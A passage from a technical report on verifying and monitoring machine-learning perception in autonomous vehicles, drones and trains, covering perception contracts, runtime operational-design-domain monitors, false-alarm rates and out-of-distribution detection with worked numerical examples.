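At the edge, the two requirements are the same. Closer to the centre, the first requirement becomes more tolerant on the side that matters, while the second becomes stricter until no real network could satisfy it. For this reason, Astorga and colleagues waived their rule near the centre, and the stability version needs a target region in which the distance no longer has to fall. A smaller target region makes the vehicle more precise but usually shrinks the derived domain.

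For the landing system, the target region was an error of less than 3.6 m from the reference path. The algorithm divides the possible states into a fine grid and computes, for each cell, an upper bound on the Lyapunov function's rate of change under any estimate the contract allows. If the bound is zero or positive in any cell outside the target region, the algorithm shrinks the range of environments and tries again.

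Li, Ji and colleagues applied this to two sets of images. The first came from a simulator, with the same ranges of light and sun angle as the earlier study. The second was Google Earth images of Heathrow and Chicago O'Hare, with varying levels of light and snow. For both sets, the algorithm found a contract and a range of conditions in which the system is stable, provided the network conforms to the contract.

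They also proved that the algorithm will eventually find such a range if the system is stable in one nominal environment, such as normal light without snow. But the range can be very small, since each round may shrink it towards that single environment. An airline would still have to decide whether the resulting domain covers enough days of the year to be useful.

### From an estimate back to the truth

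A perception contract starts from the true state, which is unknown in flight. An inverse perception contract starts from the estimate and returns a set of values that contains the true state with high probability. If errors in the lane example never exceed 0.4 m, an estimate of 0.7 m means the true offset is between 0.3 and 1.1 m, and a cautious controller can act on the worst value in that range.

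Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, tested this on a real quadcopter that had to find a pad and land on it. They trained a small network on 5,000 measurements to draw an ellipsoid around the pad's probable position. The training penalised ellipsoids that missed the true position and also oversized ones, since an ellipsoid the size of the room would always contain the pad but be useless for landing. If the ellipsoid fitted inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high, the quadcopter landed. Otherwise it moved closer and measured again.

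The quadcopter landed correctly in all 10 trials when its controller received the uncertainty of each estimate, but failed in 9 of 10 when it treated its first estimate as accurate. The camera and perception software were the same in both cases, so the gain came from the uncertainty information. Sun and colleagues note that they can't guarantee a new measurement will be better than the last.

The ellipsoids missed the true position in only 0.19% of measurements. Lengthening the camera's image buffer from one frame to five made the images lag further behind the quadcopter's motion and raised the share to 11.05%. The contract failed nearly 60 times as often in the same room and the same light, because of a software setting that no ordinary ODD would mention.

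*Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) applies the same idea to simulated cars that keep their lane behind another vehicle. For each estimate, a network generates a set of possible true states, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. Miao, the lead author, had already written a master's thesis (2024) on controllers that cope with unreliable perception.

The 54 scenarios combined three tracks, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With perfect perception, the car was safe in all of them. With the real networks, it was safe only in the nine scenarios with clear weather and failed in all 45 with fog or rain. With the correction, it was safe in 33 of those 45, and took on average only 2.8% longer to finish than with perfect perception. In the other 12, the true state was at some point outside the set that the network generated.

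The correction rescued all 15 bad-weather scenarios with the simplest steering controller, 12 with the second and 6 with the third, even though all three controllers used the same perception networks in the same weather. A statement that this perception system works in fog would therefore be meaningless unless it named the controller.

### Scoring detectors by their effect on the controller

Contracts of this kind suit numerical estimates, such as a distance. For detectors that assign objects to classes, *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a related approach based on confusion matrices, which tabulate how often a detector mistakes one class for another.

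Suppose two detectors are each tested on 100 pedestrians. The first labels 12 of them as cyclists and misses 1, while the second labels 1 as a cyclist and misses 5. If the car stops for pedestrians and cyclists alike, only the misses affect the controller, so the first detector is better for this task despite its lower accuracy (87% against 94%). One type of matrix in the survey therefore groups objects by the facts relevant to the system's task, such as whether there is something to stop for.

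Another type separates results by distance. A car that needs 25 m to stop can miss a pedestrian at 60 m and still stop in time if it detects them at 50 m. A detector that misses 10% of pedestrians beyond 50 m may well be safer than one that misses 3% within 30 m.

Engineers can turn these error rates into probabilities in a model of the whole system. For each true state, the model gives the chance of each estimate, the controller's response and the next state. Software can then calculate results such as how likely a taxiing aircraft is to leave the taxiway. Pacti, the contract tool from the first section, can also start from a required probability of success and calculate the error rates allowed for perception.

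The result depends on the dataset representing the operating conditions, which has to be shown separately. Such a model also usually samples each estimate independently given the current state, so it underestimates the risk of several misses in a row, which fog can cause.

The survey describes one method that doesn't need a network. It assumes the worst possible perception and computes the weakest conditions that any network would have to meet to keep the system safe. A perception team could receive these conditions before collecting any images, instead of learning what the controller needs from a failed test.

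### What the guarantee rests on

The proofs apply to a system in which the contract replaces the network. They carry over to the real system only if the network's estimates always satisfy the contract. In the 30 successful simulated landings inside the derived domain, 410 of about 30,000 estimates violated it, or roughly 14 per landing. The evidence that the aircraft lands safely with the real network therefore comes from the simulations, not the proofs. Nautilus wrote that Mitra's team had managed to prove the safety of landing systems, but didn't mention that the proofs require the network to always satisfy the contract.

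The researchers acknowledge the gap and argue that nobody can close it completely. Astorga and colleagues note that no formal description states which images correspond to which true state, so there is nothing to prove conformance against. They recommend extensive tests in places where extra sensors can measure the true state. Hsieh and colleagues add that engineers are already building such networks into safety-critical systems, although full verification is likely to remain difficult. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the result a statistical claim whose reliability depends on the tests.

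Those tests measure an average over the whole domain. If the 40,000 landing samples were spread evenly over a grid of 20 light levels and 20 sun angles, each cell would contain 100. The formula that gave a margin of one percentage point for the whole domain gives about 19 points for a single cell. The average could therefore mask poor performance in some lighting conditions, as it did with fog in the first section, unless the algorithm happened to remove those conditions. The formula also strictly applies only to a contract chosen before the samples are drawn, whereas the algorithm fits the contract to the same samples, so a fresh test set would make the claim firmer.

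Each landing analysis varies only two features of the environment, such as light and sun angle or light and snow. Li, Yang and colleagues say they ran similar analyses with fog and rain. These analyses don't cover features that nobody made into parameters, such as worn runway markings. The researchers also state that their guarantee makes sense only if conditions in service follow the same distribution as the samples.

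The landing studies used images rendered by a simulator and Google Earth, neither of which reproduces all the effects of a real camera. *FalconWing* (2025) describes ten landing trials with a real, very light indoor aircraft on a runway 2 m wide. In simulated replays of the trials, the aircraft landed on average 37 cm from the centreline using its camera and 15 cm using its true position. The researchers couldn't make this comparison in the real trials because they had no measurement of the true position. Checking a contract on real flights requires that measurement, which could come from a motion-capture system like the one Sun and colleagues used, or an outdoor equivalent.

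The method starts from a controller that is safe when perception is perfect. That is realistic for lane keeping or a straight approach, where a few numbers describe the state. In city traffic, the state includes every nearby road user, and their number keeps changing. A missed pedestrian is also harder to express as an error than a lane offset that is wrong by 1.2 m. Waymo's vehicle in San Antonio detected a flood, slowed, and then drove into it, so its planner would have failed the method's first step, before anyone examined the perception network. Astorga and colleagues hope to extend contracts from single images to sequences of frames, which a planner would need to remember, for example, a police officer's instruction.

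Boeing helped fund the work on lane tracking and on the quadcopter, and according to Nautilus it planned to test the approach on an experimental aircraft in 2024. The more recent *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions* (2026) adds an uncertainty estimate to a network that locates points on a runway, because the software that combines the network's output with data from other sensors needs an estimate of how reliable each measurement is. This resembles an inverse contract, but it doesn't by itself establish how much uncertainty the landing controller can tolerate.

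To use a derived domain in service, an aircraft must also be able to determine whether it is inside that domain. It can calculate the sun's angle from the time, its position and the direction of the runway. But ambient light of "0.6" is a simulator setting, which engineers would have to translate into something a sensor can measure. The aircraft would also need warning of glare early enough to break off the approach, because it may be too late by the time the network loses track of the runway.

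## Simulated driving: predicting a domain exit early enough to act

An aircraft on a camera-guided approach needs warning of glare before its network loses the runway, and an automated car needs the same kind of warning. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* (Torfah and Seshia, 2022) presents a method for learning a domain monitor that predicts, from a sequence of observations, whether the vehicle is about to exit its ODD. The method works with black-box components, meaning software that engineers can run without looking inside it.

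Torfah and Seshia define the ODD as the conditions under which using the machine-learning components does not endanger the system's safety. Engineers have to find this ODD by experiment, unlike a written one. It is close to the adequate conditions, except that it depends on whether perception and the planner together keep the vehicle safe. The closed freeway lanes that Waymo's vehicles entered in 2026 were inside the company's written ODD but would be outside an ODD of this kind.

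### What the monitor can see, and how far ahead it must look

A driving simulator provides the exact position and speed of every car. A monitor that used them could do very well in simulation but could not run on a real vehicle, so the monitor may use only quantities that the vehicle can observe while driving. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an automated plane approaching a runway with vehicles on it. Safety depends on the true distance between the plane and those vehicles, but the monitor has only their perceived positions.

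The monitor therefore cannot always tell different situations apart. *Learning Predictive Monitors for Autonomous Vehicles Using Binary Decision Trees* (Cluitmans, 2025), a bachelor's thesis that adapts the method, restates the method's strict rule for such cases. A sequence of observations belongs to the ODD only if no continuation over the next d time steps would break the safety requirement, whatever the true situation behind the observations. If a sensor reading fits both a harmless situation and a dangerous one, the monitor has to raise an alarm.

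Skurka and colleagues replace this rule with a probability. Suppose the readings imply a 90% chance that the situation is harmless and a 10% chance that it is one that leads to a collision in 60% of cases. The risk is then 0.1 × 60% = 6%, and the monitor raises an alarm if that exceeds a chosen threshold. Because engineers rarely know these probabilities exactly, the method learns a range for each and uses the highest risk the ranges allow. If the probability of the dangerous situation could be as high as 15%, the monitor reports a risk of 9%.

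The monitor must also predict an exit, because a vehicle needs time to respond. A car travelling at speed v towards a stationary obstacle t seconds away has v × t metres left, and at a deceleration a it needs v²/(2a) metres to stop. It therefore stops in time if

t ≥ v / (2a)

At a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², the car needs 0.9 seconds of warning at 30 km/h, 1.5 seconds at 50 km/h and 3 seconds at 100 km/h, plus any delay before the brakes act. Cluitmans' monitors predict one second ahead, which is enough up to about 33 km/h. Handing control to a person would take longer.

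But a longer horizon makes the strict rule less practical. Within three seconds, a pedestrian on almost any busy pavement could step into the road, so the rule would exclude most city streets. Cluitmans notes that the rule requires an alarm even if only 0.1% of continuations end badly, although driving on might be better in practice.

### Learning from simulated collisions

The method is a loop.

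1. **Simulate.** Engineers describe a family of scenes, and the simulator runs the driving software in random examples. Torfah's group wrote the scenes in Scenic, a language made for this purpose, and ran them with the toolkit VerifAI, which Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, had earlier used to build monitors for an aviation example.
2. **Label.** They cut each run into short windows of observations and label each window by whether the vehicle still met the safety requirement d steps later.
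3. **Learn.** They train a classifier, such as a decision tree, to predict the label from the window.
4. **Search for counterexamples.** They run new simulations to find windows that the monitor gets wrong.
5. **Refine.** They add those windows to the training data, train a new monitor and repeat the process until the monitor is good enough or stops improving.

A counterexample can be a missed exit, where safety fails without an alarm, or a false alarm, where the monitor raises an alarm although safety would not have failed. Missed exits are usually worse, but a monitor that always raises an alarm never misses an exit. Cluitmans therefore measured both how many runs ended in a violation and how many produced an alarm.

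His monitors had to stop a car from hitting a parked one. They used five quantities: the distance from each front corner of the car to the parked car, how fast each distance was changing, and the steering angle. Each window covered half a second, and the car braked when a monitor raised an alarm. For each scenario, he ran 50 rounds of the loop with 2,000 new simulations in each, or 100,000 in total.

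| Scenario | Runs with a collision | Runs with an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| The parked car is ahead, and the monitor is told whether it is in the same lane | None | Steady |
| Both cars start at random places on the road | Almost none after about 20 rounds | Steady |
| The car pulls out from behind the parked one | Few | Nearly 100% in some late rounds |

The first scenario only checked that the loop worked, since Cluitmans had set it up so that cars in the same lane always collided. In the second, every collision followed a missed or late warning, and braking prevented the collision whenever the monitor gave its full second of notice.

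In the third scenario, the monitor got worse with more training. The early versions already had few collisions and raised far fewer alarms than the later ones, which had overfitted to the collisions in their training data. Cluitmans recommends trying a different classifier, which might do better, and mentions later work by Torfah and colleagues that combines several decision trees by majority vote. Skurka and colleagues prove that their refinement converges on the best model of its kind, and in their experiments it was safer and more accurate than monitors learned directly from the same amount of data.

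The labels are a weak point because each run shows only one continuation. If a situation leads to a collision one time in ten, nine out of ten such windows are labelled "safe", although the strict rule puts all of them outside the ODD. Successful alarms are also hard to label, because when the monitor makes the car brake and no collision follows, the record looks the same as that of a false alarm. A loop that labelled these runs by outcome alone would train the monitor to ignore warnings that had worked. Cluitmans could not replay a run without the monitor, because braking changed the random events that followed, so he counted all alarms instead of only false ones. A company reviewing its vehicles' stops on real roads has the same difficulty.

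### Finding the component at fault

A learned monitor of this kind may predict a collision without indicating whether perception or the planner is responsible. *Leveraging Contracts for Failure Monitoring and Identification in Automated Driving Systems* (Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, 2024) addresses this with assume-guarantee contracts for each component. These contracts are used to check the system's behaviour during a run, unlike the perception contracts in the previous section, which were used for design.

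The top-level contract requires that the car never hit a vehicle in front. Goyal and colleagues divided this into contracts for perception, control and the surroundings. Perception must put each nearby car in the right lane, estimate its distance to within 2 m, and never report a car ahead as behind. Control must brake whenever perception's estimates put a car in the same lane within the braking distance plus 1 m. A model checker, which searches all possible behaviours of a simplified model, proved that the three contracts together imply the top-level one.

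They tested InterFuser, an off-the-shelf AI driving system, in the simulator CARLA. The car shared a three-lane highway with two other cars in 144 traffic situations, each in two kinds of weather, making 288 runs. It crashed in 62 of them. For each crash, the researchers checked which contracts had failed during the unbroken stretch of dangerous moments immediately before it.

| Contracts broken just before the crash | Crashes |
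|---|---|
| Perception and control | 51 |
| Perception only | 7 |
| Control only | 1 |
| Neither | 3 |

The three crashes without a broken contract exposed a mistake in the test setup. Another car had hit InterFuser's car while changing lanes and dragged it forward, and the crash sensor recorded this as a frontal collision.

The control contract only requires control to respond to the estimates it receives, so perception errors can't explain a violation. In most crashes, then, the car failed to brake even for the danger in its own estimates, and better perception alone might not have helped. Goyal and colleagues divided control further and found two faults. Sometimes the AI module detected the car ahead but calculated too long a safe distance, and sometimes it identified the danger but the car did not brake. Both faults tended to occur when another car was only partly in the lane.

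Perception violated its contract in 169 runs, and at least 107 of those runs did not end in a crash. A developer can treat these as near misses and fix the cause before it does harm. A passenger would find alarms for these violations less useful, because at most 37% of the 169 runs ended in a crash.

The contracts also left very little time to act. Only one of the 62 crashes had a moment in the dangerous stretch when the gap was still longer than the braking distance. The braking-distance formula ignores the forward motion of the car ahead, so the following car could perhaps have avoided more of the crashes. But the danger zone begins only 1 m before the point at which braking is too late under the contract, and a car closing at 10 m/s covers that metre in a tenth of a second.

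InterFuser detects nothing more than 20 m away, and the contracts also have this limit because their checks count a car as "ahead" only within that range. At 72 km/h, braking at the 4.6 m/s² that the researchers assume takes about 43 m. A stationary car 30 m ahead would therefore break no contract, even though the vehicle could no longer stop in time. The vehicle can stop within 20 m only at speeds below about 49 km/h.

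The perception check cannot run in this form on a real road, because it compares perception's estimates with the simulator's true positions. The control contract is easier to transfer, since its basic version needs only perception's estimates and the car's own position and speed. It would detect a planner that ignores a reported obstacle, but not an obstacle that perception never reported.

### Slowing, switching or stopping

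A monitor helps only if the planner can respond suitably to its warning. *An automated vehicle safety concept based on runtime restriction of the operational design domain* (Colwell et al., 2018) proposed that a vehicle keep a version of its ODD in software and restrict it when a component degrades. Cluitmans cites the paper for the conclusion that an ODD must be executable, so that software can check it during a drive.

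A car's ODD might include roads up to 100 km/h, by day and by night. If its long-range radar fails, the software might limit it to daylight driving at up to 50 km/h. The car can then finish an afternoon trip through town but can't join a motorway. If it is already on the motorway when the radar fails, the failure puts it outside its ODD although nothing on the road has changed, and it needs enough working equipment to leave safely. This approach keeps more of the service running than stopping the car after any fault. However, it depends on the car detecting the fault, and a network usually produces no fault signal when its output is wrong for an unfamiliar scene.

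*Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy* (Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that selects among several controllers. One lane-keeping network may do better in rain and another at night, depending on their training data. The monitor estimates each controller's chance of breaking the safety requirement in the current conditions and selects the one with the lowest. If even that chance exceeds the highest acceptable risk, it switches to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. With estimates of 8%, 2% and 5%, for example, it selects the second controller, but if the highest acceptable risk is 1%, it switches to the verified one.

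In two simulated driving scenarios, this was safer and performed better than methods that ignored the conditions. Averaging the controllers' outputs would have let the two unsuitable networks distort the suitable one's output. The monitor uses only the current conditions, so it doesn't anticipate changes. Luque-Cerpa and colleagues leave prediction to future work.

#### A cage with a remote driver

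In *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving*, Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues (2023) add a person to the response. They developed their "cage", monitoring software around the driving system, for a parcel van that follows a postman on his round. The software calculates a zone around the van from the van's speed and steering angle, then checks the zone for obstacles using lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. It also checks that the camera images are sharp. If either check fails, the van makes an emergency stop.

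Only a human safety driver can release the brake, usually from a remote command centre that shows the camera and lidar data. The driver can return the van to normal driving, steer it remotely or choose a limited mode, in which the van drives more slowly and the cage checks a smaller zone. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, so the smaller zone can still be long enough for the van to stop. In the team's example scenario, the van stops at a narrow stretch of road because the sides are inside its zone, and the remote driver uses the limited mode to take it through. In another part of the scenario, leaves cover the camera, and the remote driver has to ask the postman to remove them.

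The researchers tested the cage on a small model car and parts of it on a full-size vehicle in Braunschweig, Germany. After they adjusted the settings, the full-size vehicle stopped at least 1 m before a stationary obstacle at speeds of about 5 to 20 km/h. Once they had also filtered out stray lidar points, it completed several laps without a needless stop. They didn't publish rates of missed obstacles or false alarms, and they left moving obstacles for a later evaluation.

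These two checks cover only a small part of an ODD, although Aniculaesei and colleagues describe the cage as monitoring the ODD. A van with a sharp camera and a clear path would pass both checks even in a district or weather that its ODD excludes. The original design also included a monitor that recognised situations the developers had not tested, but the team did not build it for this project.

### Why most alarms are false

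Domain exits are rare, so even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Assume that one minute of driving in 1,000 involves an exit, and that a monitor catches 95% of exits but also raises an alarm in 1% of the other minutes. In 100,000 minutes there are 100 exits, of which it catches 95. The other 99,900 minutes produce 999 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 8.7%

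More than ten false alarms therefore accompany each real one. Changing the assumptions one at a time shows which of them matters.

| Minutes with an exit | Exits caught | False alarms in other minutes | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 8.7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 1% | 9.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 0.1% | 49% |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1% | 49% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 0.9% |

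Catching every exit hardly changes the share of alarms that are real, while cutting false alarms to a tenth raises it to about half. Simulation can hide how often the monitor's alarms are false, because a team that looks for dangerous scenes may end up with a test set in which half the minutes contain an exit. On that test set, 99% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

If the vehicle stops at every alarm, it makes a needless stop about once every 100 minutes, or about six times in a ten-hour day of service. These stops are a nuisance on a quiet street and a hazard on a fast road, as in Waymo's flood case. By the trade-off described there, if 8.7% of alarms are real, stopping at them makes sense only if a missed exit does more than about 11.5 times the harm of a needless stop.

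Human supervision also has drawbacks. With 1,000 vehicles on the road, the monitor would raise about 11 alarms a minute, and only one of them would be real. If a remote driver needs two minutes to examine each stop and release the brake, about 22 remote drivers would be busy at any moment, nearly all of them with false alarms. They might also start to release the brake without looking carefully.

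Slowing down at the first alarm is a better compromise than waiting for a second alarm before stopping. It is less disruptive than stopping, and it shortens the braking distance if the danger is real. If errors in successive checks were independent, two alarms in a row would be real 90% of the time, but false alarms tend to repeat, as missed detections do in fog, and waiting uses up the warning time.

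Engineers can also use what they know about when exits occur. Chen Sun's doctoral thesis, *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, feeds failure rates from earlier tests into the monitor to make its warnings more accurate. If exits occur in one minute in 100 in fog and one in 10,000 in clear weather, the table implies that an alarm is real about half the time in fog and less than 1% of the time in clear weather. The vehicle could therefore respond more strongly to alarms in fog. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) argues that a formal specification alone can't supply alarm thresholds and recommends setting them through systematic tests around known failures.

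### Exits that the simulator cannot produce

Failures that nobody knows about are harder to handle. If a simulator can vary rain and sun angle, the search for counterexamples may find a dangerous combination that the simulator's builders never considered. But it won't find failures caused by water on the lens if the simulator can't render it, however many runs the team adds. The resulting monitor might have a low error rate in every test and still give no warning when a wet lens blinds the camera.

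The simulation can also be inaccurate in what it does include. In the simulator Cluitmans used, colliding cars passed through each other, so a window in which they overlapped could be labelled "safe" because they had separated a second later. He fixed this by adding a rule that stopped the car on contact. That error was easy to notice, but an unrealistic reflection on wet asphalt would be much harder to spot.

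Skurka and colleagues learn ranges that allow for uncertainty about how likely each change of situation is, but their method requires engineers to know already which situations and changes are possible. It therefore gives no range for a situation missing from the model.

Comparing a model with a more detailed system can reveal some of what the model omits. Goyal and colleagues discovered their mistake about frontal collisions because CARLA produced an event that their simpler model did not allow for. Real driving can test CARLA in the same way, but it takes time. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor catches at least 95% of exits, a team would need to see it catch 59 exits without a miss. At one exit per 1,000 minutes, that would take nearly 1,000 hours of driving, and someone would have to identify the exits independently of the monitor.

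A monitor is more likely to detect a problem with an unmodelled cause if it looks for effects. The cage's camera check measures sharpness, so it can respond to leaves, mud or the piece of cloth the researchers used in their test without modelling any of them. A monitor that relied on a weather category would miss all three. But a monitor can only detect effects it measures, so the sharpness check would miss a flooded road if the camera image was sharp.

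## Air taxis and trains: checking declared conditions and unfamiliar inputs

Before an air taxi lands itself, it must detect whether anyone is standing on the landing pad. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a camera system for this at the German Aerospace Center, with a six-rotor drone in place of the air taxi and mannequins in place of people. A runtime monitor checks both the flight conditions and the camera image.

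The person detector is a small neural network that draws a box around each person it finds. The researchers trained it on a public collection of aerial photographs and on images from their earlier flights. It runs on the drone and processes up to 15 images a second. If it finds someone on the pad, the aircraft must abort the landing or use another pad.

### Four limits and how the drone measures them

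Torens and colleagues follow EASA in giving the detector a narrower domain than the aircraft's. They base the limits of the detector's domain on the available training data and engineering judgement.

| Condition | Aircraft | Detector's ODD | Effect on the image | Measurement in flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0–100 m | 20–50 m | People look smaller from higher up | GPS altitude minus the terrain height on a stored map |
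| Speed | 0–15 m/s | 0–10 m/s | Fast flight blurs the image | Velocity from a flight controller |
| Camera angle | ±45° | ±10° | People look different from the side | Tilt of the drone, to which the camera is fixed |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | The background stays plain and uniform | GPS position |

The aircraft's conditions also include daylight and good weather, but the domain monitor measures neither. The height check depends on the stored map, so a 5 m error in the map would shift both height limits by 5 m without warning.

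A software switch accepts the detector's results only if both the domain monitor and a second monitor that checks the image find no problem. Otherwise it filters out the image and turns on a warning light. A counter shows how many images have failed the domain check, in total and in the last 30 seconds. The pilot still sees the image and can look for people or abort the landing. The team had not yet connected the monitor to the autopilot, so the drone did not react to warnings by itself.

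Torens and colleagues leave open whether the detector may be used again once the aircraft is back within its limits. A drone hovering at 50 m could cross the height limit with every gust, and a detector that switched off and on at each crossing would be of little use to a pilot.

The lower height limit is a more serious problem, because every landing passes below 20 m, where the detector is outside its ODD. At a descent rate of 2 m/s, the last 20 m take ten seconds. An automated planner would need another sensor for those seconds, or would have to assume that a pad clear at 20 m stays clear.

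In October 2022, the team made 12 flights and recorded 6,993 images. They picked 587 at random and marked the mannequins by hand. Across all flights, the detector found 51% of the mannequins, and 74% of its detections were correct. Within the ODD, these figures were 87% and 96%.

The limits clearly separate better conditions from worse ones, but most flights outside the ODD were far outside it, for example at 80 m or with the camera tilted by 45°. No flight tested 55 m or a tilt of 15°, so the results don't show whether the limits are in the right place. Even when every declared condition held, the detector missed about one mannequin in eight.

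### Two checks with similar names

A domain monitor checks whether the conditions declared in the operational design domain (ODD) hold, while out-of-distribution detection checks whether an input resembles the training data. The literature often blurs the two. *Online Out-of-Domain Detection for Automated Driving* (2023) uses "out-of-domain" for inputs unlike the training data, whether or not the ODD covers them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* treats out-of-distribution detection as a way to tell when a system leaves its ODD. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), on railways, likens detecting ODD limits to detecting data drift, a significant change in the data since training. EASA's guidance lists the two checks as separate requirements.

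| | Resembles the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the ODD** | A sharp image from 40 m of a person on concrete. Neither check raises an alarm. | The same view through a blurred lens. Only out-of-distribution detection can raise an alarm. |
| **Outside the ODD** | The same concrete, just beyond the permitted zone. Only the domain monitor raises an alarm. | A street with parked cars, from 80 m. Both checks should raise an alarm. |

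An alarm over familiar concrete may still be justified, because the zones also keep the aircraft away from places where it could endanger people.

The blurred lens is the most dangerous case for a planner because all the declared conditions hold. A planner that treats the ODD as a guarantee of perception performance will rely on the detector, and the domain monitor will report that the system is within its ODD.

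Torens and colleagues created this case on their last flight by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 m and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, well within its ODD. The image monitor calculates four properties of each picture: brightness, strength of colour, variety of grey levels and share of pixels on edges. Perception experts had suggested these properties in interviews.

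For each property, the team fits a curve to the values in the training images and sets a cutoff beyond which there are too few images to justify trust. They can also combine the four properties into a Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how the properties normally vary together. An image might have ordinary brightness and ordinary colour in a combination that never occurred in training.

Every image taken with the tape on had an edge value of 0.01 or less, and every image taken without it had a value of at least 0.1, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups. The other three properties hardly differed between the groups. This is a clear result for one kind of fault, though the researchers didn't report how many mannequins the detector missed through the tape.

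Averages over a whole image are much less useful for detecting strange objects. Suppose a person on the pad holds an umbrella that covers 40 × 40 pixels of a 1,280 × 960 image. The umbrella takes up 0.13% of the image and barely changes any of the four properties. If the training images contained no umbrellas, the detector could miss the person without either monitor raising an alarm.

### A train and the objects on its list

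The German project safe.trAIn, which worked on obstacle detection for driverless regional trains, looked for unfamiliar objects directly. It treated checking the ODD and detecting unfamiliar inputs as separate tasks.

*Approach for Argumenting Safety on Basis of an Operational Design Domain* (Weiß, Zeller and colleagues, 2024) describes how to define and maintain an ODD, and how to gather evidence that it is sufficiently complete and consistent. Fraunhofer IKS, one of the research institutes involved, reports in *Safe.trAIn* that the project's list of rail conditions became part of a German standard, DIN DKE SPEC 99004. The standard's definition of an ODD includes "all entities relevant for the AI system", so an ODD can list objects as well as weather and track.

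*Finding Dino* (Sinhamahapatra, Schwaiger and colleagues, 2024) presents PROWL, a method that uses such a list to find objects that aren't on it. PROWL needs only five to 20 examples of each expected class. A general-purpose vision network converts these examples into features, numbers that describe what the network has picked out in an image. PROWL compares every part of a new image with the stored features and marks any part that resembles none of them as unknown. A second program outlines whole objects, and PROWL flags an object if most of its pixels are unknown.

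No public rail dataset with unexpected objects existed, so the researchers inserted objects into ordinary rail images. Their list had six classes: train car, platform, rail, fence, person and pole. They scored PROWL by dividing the overlap between the flagged area and the true area of the inserted objects by the combined area of both. Adding the outlines raised the score from 8% to 83%. Without them, PROWL also flagged vegetation and buildings, which were not on the list.

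PROWL compares an image with the declared classes, so Fraunhofer IKS describes it as detecting objects outside the ODD. It doesn't compare the image with the training data of the train's obstacle detector. If those data show only standing adults, a child crouching between the rails is an unfamiliar input for the detector, but PROWL may match the child to "person" and raise no alarm.

The project did not close this gap. In *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems*, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) review the project's list of more than 20 AI safety concerns. They consider an inadequate ODD manageable with Weiß and colleagues' process. But they could not show that the project had dealt with unreliability in rare situations. Doing so, they say, requires a detector that reliably recognises scenarios missing from the training data. Methods for detecting data drift existed, but the project had not applied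 them.

How much would such a detector need to catch? Thomas and Conrad (2025), in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, report that safe.trAIn considered a 1% probability of failure on demand appropriate. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of obstacles appear in unfamiliar images, and that perception misses 20% of those and 0.5% of the rest. The overall miss rate is

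0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.5% = 1.475%

To bring the failure rate down to 1%, out-of-distribution detection would have to catch nearly half of the misses in unfamiliar images early enough for the train to respond safely. More training data would also help. Thomas and Conrad describe dividing the ODD into many small domains and confirming that the training data represent each one, which should leave fewer unfamiliar inputs for a monitor to detect.

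### Measuring distance from the training data

A perception network's own features allow a more direct comparison between new inputs and its training data. *Enhancing Safety in AI-Based Object Detection for Autonomous Vehicles Through Out-of-Distribution Monitoring* (Chen and Wang, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology with Volvo Cars, tests this on an object detector for driving, using a four-step method.

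1. Resize the camera image to 640 × 640 pixels and run it through the first part of the object detector, which turns it into a list of features.
2. Calculate the straight-line distance between these features and the centre of the training images' features.
3. Compare the distance with a fixed threshold.
4. If the distance is below the threshold, pass the features to the rest of the object detector. Otherwise, withhold the image and produce a failure report.

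With only two features, a training centre at (2, 3) and a new image at (5, 7), the distance would be

√((5 − 2)² + (7 − 3)²) = 5

A real network has far more features, but the calculation is the same. The object detector needs the features anyway, so the check adds little computation.

Chen and Wang used images from CARLA, plus unrelated photographs from a public collection.

| Images | Typical distance |
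|---|---|
| Town10, a simulated city centre that served as the training reference | 180–200 |
| Other simulated towns | 220–260 |
| Unrelated photographs | 260–280 |

They then added increasing amounts of noise to the street images. The distance grew and the object detector's accuracy fell, which supports using distance as a warning sign. They proposed a threshold of about 240, which falls in the middle of the range for the other towns.

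To test it, they took noisy images with distances between 235 and 245 and removed those the monitor flagged. Accuracy, measured by the same kind of overlap as in the rail test, rose from 0.0284 to 0.0354. That is a 24.6% improvement, but both figures are close to zero on a scale where 1 is perfect, so the detector was failing on the images that passed the check as well as on those that didn't.

The threshold was therefore too high for these images. Chen and Wang chose it to separate groups of images, but a planner needs one that separates adequate from inadequate perception. Using the same data, engineers could set the threshold at the largest distance where the overlap is still good enough for the planner.

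It is also somewhat unclear what the distance measures. The thesis describes training the object detector on images from seven simulated towns, but its distance analysis treats only Town10 as training data. If the detector was also trained on the other towns, a distance of 250 shows only that an image differs from Town10. Chen and Wang didn't test the method on real driving images, and they note that CARLA has limited weather, lighting and vehicle types.

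### Familiar roads and known situations

Feature distance measures how unfamiliar an input is but does not describe what is unfamiliar about it. In *What Did I Learn?*, Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025) try to provide that description for a learned planner, whose input is a map of the surroundings with the positions of other road users. They represent each moment as a graph. Its nodes are stretches of lane, crossings and road users, and its links record, for example, that a car is on a certain lane or that one lane leads to another.

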